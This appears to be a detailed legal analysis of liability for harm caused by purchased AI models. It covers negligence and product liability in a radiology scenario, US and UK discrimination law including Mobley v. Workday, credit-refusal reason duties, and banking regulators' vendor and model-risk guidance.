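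**The vendor was careless.** It had found the tendency in its own tests but released the assistant without a warning. The taskforce thinks that the developer of such a specialised tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. The woman therefore has a good claim against the vendor, but she may prefer to sue the trust that treated her.

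**The trust was careless.** The vendor had told customers to remove the referring doctor's opinion before sending a scan, but the trust's managers received this warning and did nothing about it.

**Nobody was careless.** The vendor tested the assistant with thousands of misleading notes and found no problem. The trust ran a sensible trial and trained its staff, and responsible radiologists would support the quick check. The tendency appears only when a certain scanner setting is combined with a certain style of note. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

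The table shows who would be liable to the woman in each version.

| Who was careless | If the vendor is like a contractor (*Woodland*, narrow reading) | If the model is like a bought tool (*Davie*) | If the trust answers for any defect (broad reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The trust and the vendor | The vendor only | The trust and the vendor |
| The trust | The trust | The trust | The trust |
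| Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The trust |

When the vendor was careless, the choice between *Woodland* and *Davie* decides whether the woman can sue a public body that can pay or must pursue a software company that may be abroad or insolvent. Her position is worse if the careless party was the foundation model developer. The taskforce doubts that such a company would usually owe her a duty, and the trust could say that it delegated nothing to a firm it had no contract with. However, according to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

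Under the broad reading, the trust would pay alone when nobody was careless. The trust could not claim a contribution from the vendor, because the vendor would not be liable for the harm. To recover any of the money, it would need a contract that covered defects that were nobody's fault.

In practice the woman would not know which version of events had occurred, because the trust and the vendor hold the records. The taskforce suggests that a court may look generously on her evidence if a defendant failed to record something it should have. Experts could also test the assistant, for example by sending it the same scan without the doctor's note, but only while the vendor still offers the software version that read her scan. Clyde & Co expect claims to run into difficulty when nobody can reproduce what appropriate use of the AI would have generated.

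### Proposals for harm without provable fault

The gap in the bottom row predates AI, since a patient also gets no damages for negligence when a careful human radiologist misses a clot. But AI makes it harder to tell a blameless failure from a careless one, and some failures that look blameless will be negligence that the patient could not prove. Lawyers have proposed three main remedies.

#### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

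In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the basis of liability but making it easier to prove. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could then find for the claimant, but would not have to.

Many American states already allow a similar inference about defective products. Negligence law has an older version called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". One form applies when the defendant had exclusive control of what caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this form would be of little use for foundation models, because control does not distinguish careless developers from careful ones. Another form depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence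 by people in the defendant's position, and Ramakrishnan would adapt it to models. A court might find a malfunction when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety.

Ramakrishnan's main practical reason is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and many outside specialists used to work for them or depend on them for access.

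The woman could argue that a scan reader violates a clear expectation of safety when it overlooks a visible clot because of a doctor's guess. If the jury inferred that the vendor had been careless, a hospital with a non-delegable duty could be liable as well. But the vendor could still use its test results to persuade the jury that it had taken proper care, and she would then recover nothing. The California Supreme Court was stricter with the driver in *Clark*, the other 1968 brake case, and required him to prove that neither he nor his mechanics had been careless.

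The doctrine works best for obvious failures, such as a model that encourages a user to commit suicide, which is one of Ramakrishnan's examples. It is harder to apply to a missed diagnosis. Even a good diagnostic model will miss some clots, as good radiologists do, so one mistake does not show that the model malfunctioned.

#### Treating the model like an employee

Some scholars argue that users and developers should be vicariously liable when an AI system does something that would be negligent if a person did it. Under this rule, a court would ask whether a competent radiologist could have made the assistant's mistake without negligence. Since a radiologist reading the scan afresh would have seen the clot, the trust would probably have to pay even though every person involved had been careful. The rule would also stop a hospital from reducing its liability by replacing staff with software.

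Ramakrishnan objects that a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless. A court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but once most doctors use the same model, its error rate becomes the profession's, and the model can never fall below the standard. A general-purpose system may also have no human counterpart to compare it with, as in Ramakrishnan's example of an assistant that runs a house and causes it to burn down.

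These objections apply less strongly to a hospital than to a developer. A hospital uses the model for a particular job that its staff used to do, and for some years courts will be able to compare the model's work with theirs. The comparison will get harder as fewer radiologists work unaided.

The employee analogy can also protect a deployer when a model acts far outside its assigned task, because employers are generally not liable for wrongs that employees commit on business of their own. In Ramakrishnan's example, an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Ordinary vicarious liability would probably not cover the fraud. Yao reports that a California statute, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. The claimant still needs a rule that makes the defendant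 liable.

#### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the producer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the producer was careful. This rule would usually make the vendor, not the trust, pay for the woman's injury.

In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability, but it probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a clinician consults probably would not. The woman's rights could therefore depend on whether the assistant was built into the scanner or accessed over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats such software. A year later, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation before the end of 2026 and warned that any change might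 take some time.

Scholars disagree about how well American product law fits AI. Ramakrishnan thinks this law directs juries towards a product's design, when the mistake may be too little testing before release or poor monitoring afterwards. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers AI to be much like traditional products and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants, because American producers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, whereas a claim about design usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative existed.

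The European Union has gone further than either country. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over a network. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

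A patient in Paris could therefore have a claim against the vendor where the woman in England had none. The vendor might have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim, so the directive would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased model.

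## How discrimination law treats decisions made with a vendor's model

Unfair treatment by a model usually causes no physical injury, so the American tort exceptions for independent contractors rarely help the people affected. A rejected job applicant or tenant usually sues under a discrimination statute instead, and the court interprets that statute to decide who is liable. The US Supreme Court has twice declined to read a non-delegable duty into a civil rights statute. An employer or lender that buys a model can still be liable for its results, because discrimination law often treats the decision as the company's own.

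### Two refusals by the Supreme Court

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Building Contractors Association, Inc. v. Pennsylvania* (1982), the outside party was a trade union. From 1961, contracts required construction firms in the Philadelphia area to hire operating engineers, who run heavy equipment, only from lists kept by the union's Local 542. The firms' trade associations had resisted this arrangement through a ten-week strike. The arrangement's rules were neutral, but the union deliberately kept black workers off the lists or sent them to short, badly paid jobs.

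The trial judge found no proof that the roughly 1,400 employers, taken as a class, had intended or known about this discrimination. He still ordered them to meet hiring goals, partly because he thought they had a non-delegable duty to keep discrimination out of their hiring.

The claim against the employers rested on section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The Supreme Court found for the employers. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that calling a duty non-delegable merely restates it, so a court must first ask what the duty requires. He read section 1981 as banning only intentional discrimination, so employers who had not discriminated on purpose had met their duty. Congress had not made them "guarantors of the workers' rights" against other people. The vicarious liability claim also failed, because the employers could oppose the union but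 had no right to control it.

Justice Marshall dissented. As Merjian recounts, he thought the rights at stake were so important that the duty to respect them had to be non-delegable. The majority's argument is sound if section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, but it is weaker for statutes that reach further, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The employers faced no Title VII claim because the workers had not named them in their earlier complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

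The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), was about housing. The Holleys, an interracial couple, tried to buy a house in California. They alleged that a salesman at Triad, the company that had listed the house, stopped them because of race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. They sued the salesman, Triad and later David Meyer, Triad's president and only shareholder. A federal appeals court held that Meyer could be personally liable even if he had played no part in the discrimination, because he could control the salesman and because the duty not to discriminate was non-delegable.

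The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Breyer reasoned that when Congress creates a claim resembling a tort, it normally intends the ordinary rules of vicarious liability to apply. Those rules make a company liable for its salesman's acts, but they don't make the company's owner liable. A non-delegable duty would go further, and Breyer found nothing in the Act's text or history to support one.

Merjian, a civil rights lawyer, considers this a false choice, since American courts have long treated non-delegable duties as part of vicarious liability. He also objects that the court left to Congress a policy question that judges usually decide. The court did not discuss the speeches made while Congress was considering the Act, in which Senator Walter Mondale said the country might be facing its gravest social crisis ever. It also heard little argument on the issue, because the Holleys' lawyers had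 told it that the case did not raise it.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Meyer* applies. Merjian thinks it may protect only corporate officers and owners, and cites later rulings by federal trial courts in Florida, California and North Carolina that still found a non-delegable duty under the Act. Robert Schwemm, who wrote a treatise on housing discrimination, thinks the reasoning rules out the duty for every claim under the Act. Schwemm's reading seems safer to rely on for federal law, because Congress did not mention a non-delegable duty for any kind of defendant.

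Merjian's argument is stronger for state and local housing laws, which *Meyer* does not control, but it has had setbacks there too. In a 2022 Connecticut case, Carmen Lopez sued after a letting agency's salesperson learned she would pay with a housing voucher and the flat went to someone else. The state's Supreme Court held that the agency was liable for the salesperson's conduct but the flat's owners were not, because their contract gave them no control over how the agency found a tenant. A landlord who buys a tenant-screening service could make the same argument as the owners.

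### The deployer's own practice

Neither Supreme Court decision protects a company from liability for its own decisions. Title VII forbids intentional discrimination, but it also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. Since 1991 the statute has set out how such a claim proceeds:

1. The claimant shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
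2. The employer can defend itself by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a firm that uses a vendor's model to choose whom to interview. The model picks 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%). If the claimants prove that the model caused the gap, the firm must justify using it. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that it did not design the model or did not know why women scored lower. Unlike the girl in *Woodland*, the claimants do not have to prove that a contractor was careless.

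*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the decision that established disparate impact, also concerned tests that an employer had bought and outside firms had developed. A power company required workers who wanted better jobs to have a high school diploma or pass two of these standardised tests. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because they excluded black workers at a higher rate and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court did not need to decide whether a test publisher was more like a contractor or a toolmaker.

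The Americans with Disabilities Act deals with outside suppliers more directly. An employer discriminates under the Act if it takes part in a contractual arrangement that has the effect of subjecting its own applicants or employees to discrimination the Act forbids. In an example from the EEOC's guidance on this provision, an employer that hires another company to train its staff must still make reasonable adjustments for a disabled employee, such as providing an accessible venue.

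The same reasoning would apply to an employer that buys automated video interviews. If the model marks down an applicant for slow speech caused by a stroke, the employer may have to offer another form of interview, even if the vendor's product does not include one. An employer that cannot change the product therefore needs a way to interview some applicants without it.

British law reaches a similar result. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for indirect discrimination if it applies a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and cannot justify the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act treats anything an agent does with the employer's authority as also done by the employer. An employer can defend a claim about an employee's conduct by showing it took all reasonable steps to prevent that conduct, but it has no such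 defence for an agent's conduct.

### When the vendor is the employer's agent

In the leading American case about a hiring vendor, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources systems, but did not sue any of its customers. He filed the case in California, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley is a black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and according to his complaint, every application failed. One of the jobs closely matched the work he was already doing for the same company on contract. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

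In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin concluded that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

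Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office. In an earlier case, an appeals court had held an outside administrator liable for using mortality tables that resulted in lower pensions for women than for men. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

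Lin's reasoning does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants without a required licence, the spreadsheet only applies the employer's criteria. She contrasted this with Workday's software, which allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

An employer that asks a foundation model to list every applicant without a nursing licence is using it much like a spreadsheet. An employer that asks it for the ten best candidates has delegated some of the judgement. In the second case, an application vendor that designed the ranking tool seems to be in a similar position to Workday in *Mobley*. A model developer that only sold API access could argue that it supplied a general-purpose product and took on no hiring function. No ruling in *Mobley* has settled that point.

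Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know for a claim of intentional discrimination to succeed. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The employers could still face a disparate impact claim, since that does not depend on what they knew.

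She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose, but let the disparate impact claims continue.

The agency ruling means a vendor can be liable, but it does not release the employer. A vendor becomes an agent only because an employer has delegated part of its hiring, and Lin began from the rule that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions". She did not have to apply that rule because no employer was a defendant in the case. But an employer that cited her decision to blame its vendor would be close to admitting that the vendor was its agent. Under the ordinary principles that the Supreme Court endorsed in *Meyer*, that would be a reason to hold the employer liable too. The applicant could then sue either company or both.

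### One model and thousands of employers

In 2025 the dispute expanded from one man's applications to a large share of the American job market. Four more applicants over forty joined Mobley, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), District Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action, a group claim that each person must choose to join. It covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

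The order describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the applicant's CV, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that this is not a recommendation, and that customers can turn the feature off or ignore it, so they share no common practice. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over forty, is the same for everyone in the group, however much weight each employer gives the score. Workday also suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not think the alleged scale of the discrimination was a reason to tell fewer people about the case.

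The approval shows little about whether the tools are biased. At this stage the court applies a standard close to plausibility, and its approval only allows the plaintiffs to notify possible members of the group. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence.

Treating the model as a common practice also matters to Workday's customers. Lin later ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had enabled its AI features. HR Dive reports that after Workday raised concerns about competition, she let it give the names to an administrator. A judgment against Workday would not bind employers that took no part in the case, but it would give applicants evidence to use against any employer that had relied on the same scores.

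HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint against Workday in March 2026. It alleges that the tools used information such as career breaks and medical leave, which can reveal an undisclosed disability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling on 22 June that let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, but struck out a new theory that Workday was a direct employer.

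Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets existing employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin ruled for the applicants and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. A later appeal could still end the age claim without any finding about how the tools work.

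The district court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) records that the plaintiffs asked for six more months a week before their request for class certification was due in January. Lin questioned whether their lawyers could handle the case and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The hearing on class certification is now set for March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

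### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the tools scored different groups of applicants. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied them two of the most obvious sources for that comparison.

The first was the applicant data of Workday's customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. Beeler held that Workday did not control the data in the legal sense because it had no right to obtain it from its customers on demand. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that some of the outside parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

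The second was Workday's own bias testing. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected it. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned the testing in a published fact sheet, but she ruled that disclosing that tests exist does not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs did win access to reports Workday had prepared for federal agencies about its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show whether it knew of possible disparities.

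After these two rulings, an employer that owns its applicant data should expect to receive the subpoena, and needs to be able to retrieve the scores as well as the applications. Its vendor may also refuse to share its bias tests, since showing privileged results to a customer can waive the privilege. The employer then learns very little from the vendor's statement that it tests for bias, because the employer cannot see which groups the vendor compared or what the vendor found.

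The employer can run its own comparison if it has enough applicants. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing so that it stays confidential. But an employer that wants to use good results in its defence will usually have to disclose the tests behind them, including any that went badly.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. In January 2025, after a change of administration, the agency removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. An executive order that April directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and by the end of September the EEOC had moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

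In June 2026 the Justice Department supplied a constitutional argument for this policy. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion for the chair of the EEOC, concluded that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for statistics alone will protect themselves by hiring according to race. On this view, a disparity should count only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. The opinion therefore narrows each step of a Title VII claim:

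- The claimant must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose.
- Any alternative that the claimant proposes must be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

The firm that interviewed 30% of men and 18% of women could defend itself much more easily under these rules. It could argue that ranking applicants by skill is a rational way to choose whom to interview, and might not have to show that the model ranked them well. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which were still in effect when the opinion appeared, instead call for an employer in this position to produce a study linking the selection method to the job. The opinion lists as many as 34 items that the Guidelines treat as essential in documenting such a study, and calls the requirement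 unlawful.

The alternatives test may be easier for claimants to meet when the practice is a model. It is hard to know how a company would have fared without its diploma requirement, but an expert with access to a model can remove one input, such as the length of career breaks, and check whether the rankings still predict performance as well as before. A small change that narrowed the gap without making the predictions worse would meet even the Justice Department's standard, though the claimant would need access to the model to show this.

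The opinion is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against the employer despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk that the employer, Duke Power, did intend to, because it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Courts could adopt the same reasoning for Title VII, but the opinion, which guides the executive branch, does not bind them.

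Private claimants keep most of their rights for now. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an applicant can sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC, even if the agency declines to pursue it. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so it does not directly affect the collective action against Workday. Employers can defend against an age claim more easily, by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The disability statute's rule on contractual arrangements also remains in force.

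The greater loss may be in the ability to detect discrimination. Rejected applicants often do not know that a model was involved. The EEOC can demand records on everyone who applied, while most applicants would need a lawyer willing to fund a statistical case before seeing any of the data.

### California and New Jersey

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They define an agent as someone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, such as screening applicants, including when an automated system does some or all of the screening. This definition is close to Lin's test in *Mobley*, but it applies under state law. The rules also treat an agent as an employer, so the vendor and its customer can both be liable.

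California's rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make bias testing relevant to a claim or defence, including the quality of the testing, how recent it was, and how the employer responded to the results. A claimant may use an employer's failure to test against it. An employer that tested under legal privilege must decide whether to disclose the results so that it can rely on them.

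New Jersey's civil rights agency issued guidance in January 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers housing and lending as well as employment. According to the guidance, an organisation can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if another company developed it and the organisation does not understand how it works. In December 2025 the state adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that address automated hiring tools. An employer with applicants in New Jersey therefore has reason to examine a purchased model even if the EEOC would never ask about it.

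### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have an additional duty that does not depend on proof of discrimination. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It must generally give notice of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender cannot satisfy Regulation B by stating that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

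The duty to give reasons for refusing credit belongs to the lender, even when another company built the model. Suppose a credit union uses a vendor's model to score a woman's application for a car loan. The score depends mostly on her two recent job changes, but the vendor returns only the number 540 and the word "decline". The credit union cannot send her the score as its reason. If it guesses and tells her that her income is too low, it has given her a false reason, and she might spend a year trying to earn more when staying in the same job would have helped her sooner.

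A language model makes this mistake easier to make. When asked why it refused an application, it will usually give a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not be the real reason. The lender could check by changing the detail the model cited in a copy of the application and seeing whether the decision changes. If the model still refuses the applicant with a higher income, income was probably not the main reason. If a lender cannot get accurate reasons by any method, it cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

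The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, explained in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give reasons applies even to decisions made with complex algorithms. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew the circulars. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, but the proposal would not change the duty to give reasons.

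States can also act against lenders under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023, Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general also alleged that some of Earnest's refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

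The case settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes and to set up a system for overseeing them. The default rate shows why a lender needs to know what goes into a model it buys. The rate describes a college rather than the applicant's own record of repaying debts, and a lender that saw only the final score would not know that the model had used it.

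## What financial regulators expect of firms that buy models

Courts deal mostly with harm that has already happened. Financial regulators can step in earlier, because they inspect banks whether or not a customer has complained. Suppose a bank puts a vendor's chatbot on its website and assigns nobody to read the conversations. No customer has lost money, so there is nobody to sue the bank. A regulator's examiner can still ask who is in charge of the chatbot, what the bank tested and what it will do if the vendor changes the model.

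The examiner judges how the bank manages its vendor, and treats one wrong answer from the chatbot mainly as evidence of that. The examiner can therefore criticize a bank even if nobody has been hurt. If a customer has been hurt but the bank's controls were sound, the bank can avoid criticism, although the customer may still have a claim in court. Examiners' findings do not compensate anyone, and in the United States they are usually confidential.

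Regulators start from the principle that a bank keeps its legal obligations when it pays another firm to do the work, which resembles a non-delegable duty. How much they require in practice varies by country, and American regulators have recently been asking for less.

### American guidance on vendors

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their joint *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers vendor relationships from planning and selection through the contract and monitoring to termination. Under the guidance, a bank that uses a third party remains as responsible for operating safely and obeying the law as if it did the work in-house. The guidance is not limited to particular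 technologies, so it covers chatbots as well as cheque printing.

In September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| List of vendors | Banks keep an inventory of all third-party relationships | An inventory "may be useful", and banks may leave out low-risk relationships such as clerical services |
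| Vendors needing most oversight | Those that support "critical activities" | Those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm |
| Contracts and monitoring | Lists of factors to consider | No such lists |
| New vendors | May present elevated risk | Other strengths may make up for a short history or withheld information |
| The bank's own risk assessment | No stated deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |

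The proposal would give banks more freedom in how they monitor vendors. In Morrison Foerster's reading, banks would still be liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities.

Two of the changes matter especially to buyers of AI. Under the first, a bank could use a model even if its developer refuses to share information the bank asked for, as long as something else compensates for the missing information. That is realistic, because few banks can make a large developer open its records. The second, a new definition of a higher-risk relationship, suits AI less well because it depends on what would happen if the relationship were disrupted. A chatbot that keeps running while it gives customers wrong advice has not been disrupted in the ordinary sense, so a bank might classify it as low risk.

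The proposal also encourages banks to share the work of checking vendors. They could join a consortium, take part in a standard-setting organisation, or use the findings of outside auditors, consultants and law firms. The FDIC is already planning such an organisation. According to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), the FDIC is working with banking and technology trade groups on the body, which would help certify that vendors meet the regulators' guidelines. A draft term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (July 2026), describes a voluntary body run jointly by public and private members.

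Shared assessment would address a complaint that several of these trade groups had made in May. They told regulators that banks have limited leverage over AI developers and limited visibility into them, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). A certifier acting for hundreds of banks might get answers that one bank could not, but it could only assess the product in general. If one bank used a model to summarise internal memos and another used it to tell customers about missed mortgage payments, a certificate would not show that the second use was safe.

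Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026. The 2023 guidance stands until they finalise the new text, when they plan to rescind it.

### American guidance on models

Banks used statistical models long before chatbots, and separate guidance covers those models. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

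SR 26-2 has a short section on models that banks buy. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methods that a bank would have if it had built the model itself, but states that the same principles apply. For a vendor's model, sound practice includes:

- understanding the model's design, the reasoning behind it, the data used to develop it and how well it performs
- validation, meaning a check by people independent of those who built the model that it works for the intended use, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it
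- continued monitoring, including a comparison of the model's outputs with what actually happened
- recording and justifying any changes made to adapt the model to the bank.

A bank can test and monitor a model it buys without seeing the vendor's code. Suppose the model estimates how many borrowers will default. Before using it, the bank asks the vendor which loans the model was trained on and finds that nearly all were made in years of low unemployment. The bank tests the model on its own past loans and approves it for small loans only. The model predicts that 2% of a group of new borrowers will default within a year, but 5% do. The bank can then adjust the model's estimates, ask for a new version or stop using it.

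Comparing a model's output with real events works well for loans, because each loan is eventually repaid or not, but less well for a chatbot. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she cannot dispute a payment, she may give up, and nothing in the bank's records will show that the answer was wrong.

SR 26-2 does not cover the chatbot, because a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, along with agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell list both limits among the main changes from SR 11-7, along with a narrower definition of "model" and streamlined expectations for validating vendors' products.

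Because of the exclusion, SR 26-2 applies if a bank buys a conventional statistical model to score loan applications but not if it uses a foundation model, even though the foundation model is harder to understand and the applicants face the same decision. But the footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. A careful bank would probably validate both models in much the same way.

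Even a large bank with a conventional model has no duty to follow SR 26-2. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", because the text sets no enforceable standards. Examiners therefore cannot criticise a bank that skips validation for departing from the guidance. Under another footnote, however, they may still act if the bank's poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

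When the agencies issued the new guidance, they promised to request information from the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the request would come "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### What binds a bank that uses a chatbot

An American bank with $8 billion in assets might buy a chatbot built on another company's foundation model. SR 26-2 does not cover the chatbot, and the bank is smaller than the banks it usually applies to. The 2023 guidance covers the bank's relationship with the vendor but is not binding. That leaves ordinary law, which applies to the bank whether a person or a chatbot deals with its customers.

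A customer tells her bank's chatbot that she did not make a $400 cash withdrawal on her statement. The chatbot replies that cash withdrawals are final, and she drops the matter. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank must investigate errors that customers report in time. It may require customers to report errors to a particular telephone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring them there. The chatbot did not refer her, so the bank has probably broken Regulation E, and it could not defend itself by showing that the vendor had trained or configured the chatbot badly.

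Federal law also forbids banks to deceive customers, and a false statement can be deceptive even if nobody intended to deceive. If the chatbot helps decide on loans, the bank must comply with the laws that prohibit credit discrimination and require lenders to give reasons for refusal. One set of binding standards, on protecting customers' information, does cover how banks manage vendors. A bank must choose its service providers with care, require them by contract to keep the information secure, and monitor them where the risk justifies it. Those standards would help if the vendor leaked the customer's account number, but they do not address whether the chatbot gave her accurate information.

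An examiner can also act against an unsafe or unsound practice, but a rule the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026 makes that harder. It defines the phrase and sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners tell a bank to fix. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the result as a higher bar, and Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. For a bank with $8 billion in assets, one customer's $400 loss is not a material risk, and neither is having no one read the chatbot's conversations until the mistakes become numerous or expensive.

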